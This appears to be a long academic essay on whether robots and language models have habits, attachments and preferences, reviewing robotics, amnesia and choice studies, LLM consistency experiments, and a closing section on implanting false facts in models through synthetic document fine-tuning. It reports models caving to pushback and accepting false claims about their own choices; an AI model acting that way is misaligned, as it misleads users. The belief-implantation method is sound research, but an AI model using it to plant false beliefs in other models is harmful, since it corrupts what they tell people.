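In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) used a version in which neglecting a node has a sharper effect. Each node starts with a weight of 1,000, loses 5 per time unit and stops affecting the robot when its weight reaches zero, so a node that is never visited lasts 200 time units. If too few active nodes are near the robot's state, its motors change at random.

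This suggests a way to distinguish such a habit from a stored value. If an experimenter held the robot still for long enough, the habit would disappear, but the lever agent's values would survive any length of confinement because they change only after a press. If both are free to act but get no reward, the agent's tendency to press weakens, while the robot's habit grows stronger.

The 2022 robots moved around a source of light and sound that travelled in a circle. Some could only see the source and others could only hear it. Several quickly and permanently settled into a single pattern, but one seeing robot developed a set of patterns, including following the source and avoiding it. This robot formed one habit at about 250 time units, dropped it and returned to it at about 1,250. Over 50 runs with each sense, the motor settings of robots with the same sense were more alike than those of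 robots with different senses. The habits therefore depended on what the robot could sense as well as on its past.

### Norms and whirlpools

Egbert and Barandiaran argue that robots like these have problems of their own, unlike most AI. A self-driving car that takes a hungry passenger to a restaurant is solving the passenger's problem. Their robots have no task at which they could fail, but a habit lasts only if the robot keeps performing it, so in their view the habit *needs* to be performed. This gives the habit a norm, by which whatever keeps it going is good for it and whatever interrupts it is bad.

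One can object that a whirlpool also lasts only while water flows through it. It may form again after someone stirs it with a stick, but we don't conclude that it prefers to keep turning. Egbert and Barandiaran themselves compare habits to Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a liquid heated from below and vanish when the heat is turned off. They also compare habits to living cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves. To defend the claim about norms, they need to explain what a living cell does that a whirlpool does not.

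An agent is usually said to regulate itself. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (Woolford and Egbert, 2022) adopts a definition in which an agent adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings according to norms set by what it needs to survive. A bacterium that swims towards food meets this definition, but a whirlpool doesn't, because it doesn't move to deeper water when the stream runs low. The 2014 robots are closer to the whirlpool. They drift back to a familiar pattern after a disturbance, but their program never checks whether a movement helped the pattern continue.

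Woolford and Egbert's own controller checks whether its movements work. It consists of linked units, each of which handles one stage of an activity and stores past movements as nodes. If a unit brings the robot to the state in which the next unit can work, the program reinforces the movements that led there. If the next unit then fails, the program inhibits those movements.

Woolford and Egbert tested it with a robot that had to catch falling circles and dodge falling diamonds. At first the robot moved at random. Over 64 runs, the robots caught 37% of the first 20 circles and 97% of the last 20, and the share of diamonds they avoided rose from 76% to 99%. Woolford and Egbert gave the robots no score, but arranged the surroundings so that a wrong response disrupted the sequence of units. A missed circle, for example, reappeared three times as far above the robot as a caught one.

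This answers the whirlpool objection better, but the designers fixed the network of five units in advance, along with the conditions for passing from one to the next, so the norm the robot followed was largely theirs. The habits in the 2014 experiment could arise without a designer's plan but hardly regulated themselves. So neither experiment shows a robot regulating itself by a norm that arose from its own habits. Egbert and Barandiaran left open in 2014 whether a single habit is enough for agency, and other researchers have criticised this family of models as too minimal.

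Even if a habit has a norm, that norm may not be the robot's own. A smoker's habit lasts only if the smoker keeps smoking, but many smokers would like to stop. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm the organism that has it. What keeps the habit going is therefore unreliable evidence of what the smoker prefers.

A preference also has to rank one thing above another. The seeing robot had several habits, but the nodes closest to its present state determined which one it performed. It resumed its old habit after 1,000 time units because its sensors and motors happened to come near the old nodes. Suppose a wall blocks the robot's usual circuit and there is a clear space for circling beyond it. A robot that prefers circling should find a way round, but the habit robot will reach the space only if its nodes, or chance, take it there.

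It is also hard to say that the robot has a belief. Egbert and Barandiaran deny that the nodes are representations, because they stand for nothing beyond the movements they help to produce and no other part of the program uses them. A representationalist may reply that each node carries information about a past moment and that the program uses it. But the 2014 version uses the recorded change in the motors and not the one in the sensors. It never predicts what the robot will sense next, so it has no expectation that could turn out false.

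### The marks of attachment

In everyday speech, people are attached to their old ways, but also to a husband or a blanket. Wonderly (2016), in *On Being Attached*, draws on the work of the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth, who studied the tie between infants and the people who look after them. There are four main signs of it:

- **Seeking closeness.** The infant tries to stay near its caregiver. Wonderly widens this to a lasting desire to engage with something, since Blake, a two-year-old in one of her examples, wants to hold his blanket and not merely to be near it.
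- **Disturbance at separation.** The infant cries or clings when the caregiver leaves.
- **Use as a secure base.** The infant explores unfamiliar places from the caregiver's side and returns when something frightens it. On his first day of pre-school, Blake won't play with the other children until his mother fetches the blanket from the car.
- **Refusal of substitutes.** Blake rejects a new blanket that is virtually identical to his own. Ainsworth held that nobody else can completely take an attachment figure's place.

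Wonderly defines attachment partly by feelings. The attached person feels more secure and capable with the object, and less so without it. In a robot, one can study the corresponding behaviour, such as whether it stops exploring when its caregiver leaves, without deciding whether it has feelings.

Psychologists have turned similar signs into tests for animals. In *Attachment behavior of adult dogs living in rescue centers*, Gacsi, Topal and colleagues require an animal to tell the attachment figure from others, prefer to be near that figure, and respond differently when that figure leaves or returns than when anyone else does. A dog's whining whenever it is alone is therefore not enough to show attachment.

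Attachment also differs from caring. Olivia, another of Wonderly's characters, is obsessed with a co-worker and sabotages his college application so that he will stay nearby. She is attached to him but doesn't care how his life goes. Conversely, a man can care deeply about a sister he rarely sees and get on well without her. A robot could therefore be attached to its caretaker without caring about the caretaker's welfare.

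An attachment can also outlast what made it useful. Wonderly notes that infants stay attached to caregivers who look after them badly, and that some adults stay attached to abusive partners.

### Robots that imprint on a distance

Soon after hatching, many birds become attached to something they see and follow it as if it were a parent. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz made this behaviour, called *imprinting*, famous by raising geese that followed him. In *From Imprinting to Adaptation* (2005), Blanchard and Cañamero reproduced part of it in a Koala, a small wheeled robot with infrared sensors that detect how close things are.

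When somebody switches the robot on, it stores the reading from its front sensors as a goal, then updates it by the rule

new goal = old goal + learning rate × (present reading − old goal)

The rule has the same form as the lever agent's, but it tracks a sensor reading instead of a reward. The learning rate starts at 1, so the first reading becomes the goal, and then falls towards 0, so later readings hardly change the goal. The robot moves to reduce the difference between the goal and the current reading, at a speed proportional to that difference.

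Blanchard and Cañamero ran ten tests in which a cardboard box was close to the robot at switch-on and ten in which it was further away. They recorded the goal, the present reading and the robot's speed. The goal varied at first and then settled, even though an experimenter kept moving the box. The robot followed the box when it moved away and reversed when the box came closer than the learned distance. It did the same when a person replaced the box.

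They then gave the robot a need for touch. Its *comfort* rises when somebody touches a sensor on its side and falls when nobody does, and it beeps more often the lower its comfort is. The robot also learns goals over several time scales. When its comfort is high, it gives more weight to recent experience and makes less effort to reach a goal. When its comfort is low, it seeks the readings it learned over a longer period.

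In one session of about two minutes, the experimenters switched the robot on with nothing in front of it. It imprinted on empty space and backed away when a person approached. When they touched its side and approached again, it stayed. They remained in front of it for a while and kept touching it. When they left and stopped touching it, its comfort fell and it drove forward until it found something in front of it.

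This design can make a goal outlast its reason. Suppose a robot has learned over a long time to associate having something close in front of it with being touched, and then people stop touching it. Its comfort falls, so it relies more on the old goal and seeks closeness hardest when closeness no longer helps. Blanchard and Cañamero expect the older goals to change too if the new experience continues long enough.

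Hiolle and Cañamero, in *Developing Sensorimotor Associations Through Attachment Bonds*, removed another piece of built-in knowledge. Their 2007 Koala robot stored a distance in the same way but had to learn how to keep to it. The program strengthened the link between a movement and the situation ("too far" or "too close") when the movement reduced the error, and weakened it when the error grew. The researchers recorded the distance, the error and the strength of the links. The robot learned to back away from a person who came too close, but a sudden approach weakened that link because the robot couldn't distinguish the effects of its own movements from the effects of the person's.

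A version of the robot that could also turn sometimes lost the caretaker. When the caretaker is out of range, the error stays large and steady, and the program then switches between turning and driving forward or backward. This may bring the caretaker back into range, but the robot has no information about where the person has gone.

### Robots that call for help

The Koalas seek closeness but do not use anybody as a secure base. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) models this use of a caregiver. Its robot explores and learns about its surroundings, and new or confusing things raise a variable called *arousal*. When arousal is low, the robot moves on to something else. When it is medium, the robot keeps studying what is in front of it, and when it is high, the robot calls for its caregiver. A person can lower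 the arousal by touching the robot or coming into view, and the robot then goes back to exploring. If nobody comes, the arousal falls slowly by itself. A "needy" robot calls more often than an "independent" one, and the 2014 robot can move between these styles depending on how readily the person responds.

In *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues used a similar program in an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a children's play mat. The person could again comfort the robot or leave it to cope. In *Assessing human reactions to different robot attachment profiles*, people played with two AIBOs, one of which needed less attention, and rated each in a questionnaire. Such ratings measure how people experience the robots, but not whether the robots are attached to them.

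### The substitution test

None of these experiments offered the robot a replacement caregiver to see whether it still sought the original. To test this, Anna could look after a robot until its behaviour towards her has settled. She then leaves and Ben takes over, responding to its calls at least as quickly as she did and touching it at least as often. The experimenters count the robot's calls and time how soon it starts exploring again, both with Ben and with nobody there. Finally, Anna comes back, and both people stand at the same distance from the robot.

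If the robot is attached to Anna, it should go on calling or searching for her for some time even while Ben is meeting its needs, and it should go to her when both are there. This behaviour is evidence of attachment only if the robot has had a chance to learn that Ben meets its needs as well as she does. Otherwise it may just not have learned this yet, like the rats that had to taste the sucrose again before they stopped working for it.

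The Koala would fail at once because, as Blanchard and Cañamero acknowledge, it learns only one feature of its caretaker, the distance. If Ben or a cardboard box is placed where Anna stood, the robot's sensors give the same reading and it stays where it is. The AIBO is a better candidate in other respects, because it shows something like distress and explores more once a person has calmed it. But Hiolle and colleagues describe it as calling for a human who is present, with nothing to make it wait for a particular person, and anyone who touches it lowers its arousal.

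The Koala seeks closeness, and if it has the need for touch, it also beeps when contact stops. The exploring robots come close to using a person as a secure base. All of these robots accept a substitute. They also don't meet Gacsi and colleagues' standard for separation, because they respond to any loss of contact or help rather than to a particular person leaving.

Whether this rules out attachment depends partly on the definition. Rabb, Law and colleagues (2021), in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, treat weak and strong attachment as the ends of a spectrum, so the AIBO's behaviour could be called weak attachment. *Attachment security and relational networks* challenges the usual focus on pairs and argues that people can get their sense of security from a network, even if no one member could provide it alone. A child who settles with either of two grandparents may still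 be attached to both. Infants also accept some care from other people but still need their own caregiver. Accepting a replacement some of the time is therefore evidence against attachment, but it doesn't rule attachment out.

In Wonderly's example, Olivia feels more secure when she strokes her kitten's fur. Other things comfort her just as well, and she isn't distressed when the kitten is away, so Wonderly concludes that she isn't attached to it. The AIBO is in much the same position with each person who touches it, including Anna, because it needs comfort but not from anyone in particular.

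The Koala would never favour Anna over a box at the same distance, so on a dispositional account it has no tie to her. One might object that it never knowingly accepts a replacement, because it cannot tell the difference. Blake would also cuddle a perfect copy of his blanket if his mother secretly swapped it, and nobody would infer that he had never been attached to the original. But Blake would protest if he saw the swap, whereas nothing could reveal a swap to the Koala. The distance it stored did come from Anna, which might matter to whether it remembers her, but this does not affect what it seeks.

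A camera would not be enough to change this. Suppose the robot also stores the colour of Anna's red jumper. It will now reject Ben in his blue one, but if they swap jumpers, it may accept him and reject her, because it is seeking a red thing at a certain distance. To be attached to Anna, it would have to keep track of her when she changes clothes and reject Ben even when he wears the red jumper.

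## Choices whose making has been forgotten, in people and language models

The Koala robot retained the distance it had learned from Anna but had no record of Anna herself. Similarly, people with severe amnesia can like someone without remembering what that person did to make them feel that way. A language model's record of its own choices is normally text, so researchers can delete it, falsify it or credit it to another model, and then watch what the model does.

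### Likings that outlast a story

People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder linked to heavy drinking, have great difficulty forming memories they can later recall. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, showed patients photographs of two men and gave them an invented life story for each. One man had done noble things, such as saving a life, and the other immoral things, such as abusing his wife. About 20 days later, the patients recalled almost nothing of the stories, yet 78% preferred the good man. They also rated the bad man less favourably, so they seem to have kept an opinion of the two men as well as a preference between them.

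The patients' ratings were less extreme than those of people without amnesia. Forgetting the stories may have weakened the patients' opinions, or the patients may have taken in less of the stories to begin with.

*The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) describes an amnesic patient whom Tranel and Damasio studied. The patient could not recall having met any of three experimenters, but still preferred dealing with the one who had been kind on earlier days over the neutral one, and with the neutral one over the one who had been curt.

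On a dispositional account, these patients have real preferences, because they rank one person above another and act on the ranking. But they cannot correct a preference when they have forgotten its source. If somebody told a patient that the story about the wife was false, he would have no way of knowing that this should change his opinion of the man in the photograph.

Forgetting can change a judgement. Olson and colleagues asked 23 students to rate people who had been lucky or unlucky, such as a man stuck in a lift for three hours. The students slightly preferred the unlucky people, rating them 4.00 on a six-point scale and the lucky people 3.79. Other participants, who gave their ratings only after a delay, preferred the lucky people. Olson and colleagues suggest that people automatically associate others with the good or bad things that happen to them, and that conscious sympathy for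 the unlucky counteracts this only while people remember who was unlucky. So when an agent has forgotten its reasons, an observer can't assume that it still favours what it favoured when it knew them.

### Does a forgotten choice change what people like?

Choosing something may make people like it more. In 1956 Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate them all again. They now rated the chosen appliance higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap *spread*. According to Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, it happens because people feel discomfort when their actions and attitudes conflict, and change their attitudes to fit their actions. This explanation seems to require that people remember what they did.

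Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 amnesic patients and 12 people of similar age. Participants ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked. Each then chose between two pairs of prints, one containing their 4th and 10th favourites and the other their 6th and 12th. Later they ranked all the prints again.

The spread was 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the others. The experimenters then asked which prints had been in the two pairs and which pair the participant had chosen. Both groups scored close to chance on the first question. Of the prints they identified correctly, the people without amnesia correctly classified 91% as chosen or rejected. The patients correctly classified 44%, which is no better than chance. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that choosing can change what people like even if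 they can't remember the choice. They acknowledged that the change might have happened at the moment of choosing, while the patients still had the choice in mind.

Chen and Risen raised a statistical objection to experiments of this kind in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for print A and 5 for print B, but small errors lead her to rate both at 5.5. When she has to choose, she takes A because she likes it more. When she rates the prints again, she is unlikely to make the same errors, so on average she will give A a 6 and B a 5. The gap between her ratings has grown by a point although her tastes haven't changed.

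Researchers can check for this by having people make the choice only after the second rating. Choosing can't have caused any spread that appears in that order, so only extra spread in the usual order counts as an effect of choice. Lieberman and colleagues did not use this control. They found no spread in a second set of prints that nobody chose between, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the problem comes from using people's choices to sort the prints, and the second set wasn't sorted that way.

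Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as it stands, but they accept that spread can sometimes appear without a change in preference. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments that avoid this problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

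In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014) tested whether the effect needs memory. They had people rate holiday destinations on an eight-point scale and used the control order. The extra spread was 0.64 points when they reminded people of their choices during the second rating, and 0.25 points when they did not. Without reminders, only the choices that people later remembered produced any extra spread.

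Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, then gave a similar task to 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment that mainly affected their memory. Like Lieberman's patients, these patients showed a large spread. But for forgotten choices, the spread was no larger than when the patients chose after the second rating. The results for forgotten choices were 4.4 times as likely if choosing had no effect as if it had one.

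This is good evidence against Lieberman and colleagues' conclusion, but it has a weakness. Chammat and colleagues counted a choice as remembered if the patient correctly said what had happened to both destinations. Patients did this 26.8% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, so many of the "remembered" choices were probably guesses. If people guess that they chose whatever they now like, the pairs whose ratings had shifted most would tend to count as remembered even if nobody recalled anything. The result still held when Chammat and colleagues also required patients to say they remembered the choice, which makes this explanation less likely.

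Some evidence supports the other side. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012) asked students to rate odours, choose between pairs of them and rate them again, both on the same day and a week later. The ratings shifted towards the students' choices even when the students had forgotten those choices, but the experiment lacked the control order.

The result with the two photographs is safer because Johnson and colleagues decided which man to present as good, so the patients' preference can't simply reveal a taste they already had. A liking can therefore outlast the information that produced it, but it is doubtful whether choosing alone has any effect once the choice has been forgotten.

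### A model with its first answer hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran an experiment on language models that would be impossible with people. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could make its advice agree or disagree with the first answer, or blank it out. In half of the conditions the model could see its own first answer in the conversation, and in the rest the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

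Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The table gives the share of cases in which its final answer differed from its first.

| Condition | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When Gemma could see its earlier answer and the advice was blank, it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

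When a person chooses, their brain changes, and some of that change may survive amnesia. Gemma's weights stay the same whatever it answers, so its choice can affect what comes next only through the text, and hiding the answer removes that effect. The model still often gives the same answer again, because the question and the weights that led to it haven't changed. It is then working the answer out afresh, not standing by its earlier choice. Chen and Risen similarly argue that a choice may only reveal what somebody already favoured. If the purchasing assistant keeps ordering from a competitor after its notes are gone, it may do so because it would have picked that competitor anyway.

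Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was only copying the visible answer. They gave it an easy task, picking the even one of two numbers, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time but its own answers only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question.

The last row of the table shows the most surprising result. Gemma was no longer reluctant to change the visible answer when the researchers told it that the answer came from a different model of similar size. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. But people in human writing often defend their own answers more than other people's, and a model could have learned this pattern without having a general drive for consistency. Such a drive might also lead the model to give extra weight to advice that supports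 its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found almost no sign of this when the answer was hidden, and when it was shown, the model's confidence was already too high for them to tell.

The model also gave far too much weight to disagreement. When there are two options, advice that is right 50% of the time gives no information. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer in response to such advice more often than not, unless its confidence in the first answer was above about 0.77. The model therefore appeared stubborn or easily swayed depending largely on whether the line showing its first answer was visible.

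### An essay that changes the model's opinion

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried another classic dissonance experiment. People who agree to write an essay against their own views often move towards the position they argued for, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Lehr and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about a topic in statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin as a leader, telling it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions".

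In 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after writing a positive essay about him than after the statistics essay, and much lower after writing a negative one. In another 900 conversations, the researchers either ordered it to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when they gave an order and 4.2 when they offered a choice. The researchers also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays to check whether GPT-4o simply wrote better ones when it had a choice. Differences in quality did not explain the result.

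In standard deviations, these gaps are far larger than any found in people, but they don't show that the model's opinion moved further than a person's would. A standard deviation here measures how much one model's answers vary between conversations, which is probably much less than opinions differ between people.

Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may occur because positive words early in a conversation can make later words more positive. They argue that this can't explain why choice matters, and infer that the model has something that functions like a human sense of self. However, the offer of a choice is also text that the model reads. If the model has learned from human writing that people who volunteer to defend something usually agree with it, the offer should increase the shift. This explanation is compatible with their suggestion that the model is mimicking people,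 but it weakens their inference about a sense of self.

The model also still has access to the reason for its new opinion, because the essay is still in the conversation. The researchers had turned off ChatGPT's memory feature, so neither the essay nor the shift could carry over to a new conversation. They could test how much the shift depends on the essay by blanking out the essay before asking for the rating, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the first answers. If the rating stayed high, the wording of the request would have been enough to produce it.

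On Schwitzgebel's account of belief*, an opinion should stay fairly stable until new evidence turns up. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moved without any new evidence, since the model wrote the essay from what it already knew. The opinion is at best an in-between case of belief*.

### Defending a choice one never made

People often explain a choice with reasons that can't have been the real ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

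Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they preferred, then secretly handed them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had never made. This is called *choice blindness*. In later experiments, participants came to prefer the face they wrongly thought they had chosen. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because the experimenters decided which face participants would think they had chosen. Chammat and colleagues suspect that the effect still depends on memory, in this case of the false information.

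Wu tried the same trick on 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI-written answers, the kind of comparison companies collect to train language models. Participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next screen showed a confused answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, as if the participant had chosen it, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

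Wu then tested fifteen language models from eight providers, all since overtaken by newer models. Each model chose the better of two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to explain further. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and direct after being told it had chosen that answer.

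Unlike the people in Johansson's experiment, who had to rely on memory, the models could still read their first choice in the conversation. The models that accepted the false claim therefore failed to use a record that was available to them.

In another version, the models first gave only a label such as "B", without an explanation. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still objected almost every time. Wu takes this to show that some models match text rather than monitor themselves. That may be too harsh, since it is hard to see how else a model could find out what it chose earlier in a conversation. A person who checks a diary also relies on text. The better criticism is that some models need a written explanation to detect a contradiction that the label alone makes clear.

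Wu also told the models correctly what they had chosen but pressed them to change their minds. Of the thirteen models that allowed a fair test of this, half gave in at least 91.4% of the time. Many of these models had objected reliably when Wu misreported their choice. So a model may know what it chose and still drop the choice as soon as somebody objects, in which case the choice is poor evidence of a preference.

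### A secret choice that never existed

In Wu's experiment the models had made a choice. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked whether a model can report a past choice it never made. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The models later had to say which option they had chosen, and their answers were spread across all ten.

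The model cannot have made a separate secret choice in each game. A model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far, and both were the same in every game up to the word "DONE". If the model later gives 3 in one game and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen when the software picked that answer, since it picks each word partly at random from those to which the model gives a high probability. If the model had secretly made the same choice in every game, it should have named the same option each time.

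Shkolnikov also ran games in which the conversation stated the secret choice, for example that it was number 8. The models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov asked what the chosen option was instead of asking for its number, both models were right in all 160 cases. They also gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, whereas their answers kept changing when no choice had been stated. A model with no secret thus produces the same pattern of changing answers that other researchers had interpreted as a model changing its beliefs about its secret.

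These models can evidently keep a secret choice if there is a record of it. The experiment doesn't apply to a model that writes private notes before it replies, because the notes could contain a choice and differ from game to game.

Explanations followed the same pattern. The models repeated the reason for a choice if the conversation contained one, and otherwise produced a reason that fitted. Shkolnikov points out that a later explanation may therefore justify a choice it played no part in.

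This makes it risky to trust the purchasing assistant's explanation for avoiding a supplier after somebody has deleted its notes. It may correctly say that the firm delivers late, but it could have guessed this because lateness is a common reason for avoiding a supplier. A better test would use two copies of the assistant, one that learned to avoid the firm because of late deliveries and another that learned to avoid it because of overcharging. If both blame late deliveries once their notes are gone, their explanations don't come from their original reasons. If each gives its original reason, something must have preserved it, perhaps a summary that nobody deleted.

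### Whose past is it?

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue that what matters is whether an agent treats a past as its own and acts on it. They call such an agent a *functional self*. It has four components:

- *Self-attribution*: the agent distinguishes what belongs to itself from what belongs to others.
- *Autobiographical memory*: it keeps information about events that it regards as its own past.
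- *A self-model and beliefs*: it represents its own abilities, character and opinions.
- *Goals and evaluations*: it has lasting commitments and judges possible outcomes by them.

Each component counts only if changing it would change what the agent later decides. An agent that says it likes chocolate but never picks chocolate is only describing itself. Yoshizawa and Kanai leave open whether such an agent feels anything, though they argue people should consider its interests in case it matters morally.

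Their most distinctive test changes the record of who made a commitment. Suppose the purchasing assistant's notes contain the line "I promised this supplier our next order of castings", and the assistant keeps the promise even though a competitor is cheaper. An experimenter then edits the line to say that a buyer at another firm made the promise. Yoshizawa and Kanai predict that the assistant will be less inclined to place the order. The alternative view is that ordinary agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals and plan, explains everything the assistant does. They think that if this were true, the edit would make no difference, because the content of the goal is the same.

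That prediction seems wrong. Promises normally bind only those who make them, and an ordinary planner can take this into account. Accounting software pays only its own company's bills, and we can explain this without crediting it with a self. If the assistant drops the order after the edit, it may only be applying the rule that it need not keep other people's promises.

A better test would use something for which ownership shouldn't matter, and Kumaran and colleagues' experiment comes close. An answer about a city's latitude is no more likely to be right because Gemma gave it than because a similar model did, yet Gemma was much less likely to change the answer when it appeared as its own. Ordinary planning doesn't explain this well. Self-attribution might, but so might a habit of wording learned from human texts. Yoshizawa and Kanai suggest separating these explanations by varying the names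 and pronouns to see whether the effect follows the relation of ownership or merely a familiar word such as "your".

They have not run their tests, and they expect many current agents with memory to pass the basic versions. Passing would therefore show only that an agent's records about itself affect what it does, which is much less than most people mean by a self. A harder test uses commitments that arose in earlier conversations, that no current instruction tells the agent to honour, and that put the agent at a disadvantage if it keeps them. An agent that merely follows its latest instructions should drop them.

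Yoshizawa and Kanai define a functional self by what an agent now holds and how the agent uses it, regardless of its origin. If a model accepts Wu's false claim about its choice and lets the claim guide later decisions, the false choice therefore becomes part of its functional self. Under a causal theory of memory, the model would not count as remembering that choice. The "autobiographical memory" in their proposal is thus closer to a belief about one's own past than to memory in this stricter sense.

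An agent can also lose this component and keep others. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, studied W.J., who temporarily lost access to her memories of particular events after a head injury. She described her own character much the same way during the amnesia as after it. Yoshizawa and Kanai can accommodate her case because they measure each component separately and set no minimum for having a self. Similarly, the purchasing assistant might forget the cracked castings but still describe itself as a buyer that pays extra for reliability, and keep buying that way.

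Yoshizawa and Kanai suggest storing the same memories and commitments either in files that an agent reads at the start of each session or in a model's weights through fine-tuning. If only the function of these memories and commitments matters, the agent should behave the same way in both cases, provided it can draw on them equally well. A promise stored in the weights would be much harder to reassign, because there may be no single line to edit.

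## False facts implanted in language models by training

Researchers can train a language model to treat a false statement as true, then question it with no information about the statement in its context. The model can no longer consult the documents it was trained on, so if it still acts on the statement, its behaviour has outlasted its evidence. The researchers invented that evidence, so they know exactly what it was, as Johnson and colleagues did with the life stories they gave to amnesic patients.

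### How to implant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

The researchers used a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, including some background and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revised them to remove inconsistencies. The researchers put a fixed marker at the start of each document, mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama to predict the text. Without the marker and the web pages, Llama tended to bring up the false fact when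 answering unrelated questions.

The facts were of four kinds:

- events after the end of the model's original training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events that did not happen but could have, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
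- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance and not the square.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others. In *prompting*, the instructions at the start of the conversation assert the fact. The team had another model write 20 persuasive versions of these instructions and used the one that worked best. In *model editing*, a program directly changes the weights that link a subject to one of its attributes, such as those linking baking a cake to 350°F.

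### Three measures of depth

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, because a model that has only memorised a sentence can still repeat it when asked. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which should be higher if its ovens run hotter. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

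Both prompting and training on documents made Llama use most of the facts in such tasks, though not the egregious ones. Editing usually changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged. Editing can work better with simpler facts. In an example described in Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and its output then included the claim that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. But the editing method requires a short subject and a short object, and Slocum and colleagues' facts were whole stories that did not divide neatly into such pairs.

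The results for the most recent events are weaker evidence than they look. The unmodified model also tended to favour the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events hadn't happened.

The second measure was resistance to challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, they showed it a text containing the false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some argued that the second model was mistaken.

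Longer reasoning also made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F.

For the third measure, they trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell true statements about general knowledge from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most of these, the probe classed the false statement as true and the real fact as false, whether the model had been prompted with the false fact or trained on documents containing it.

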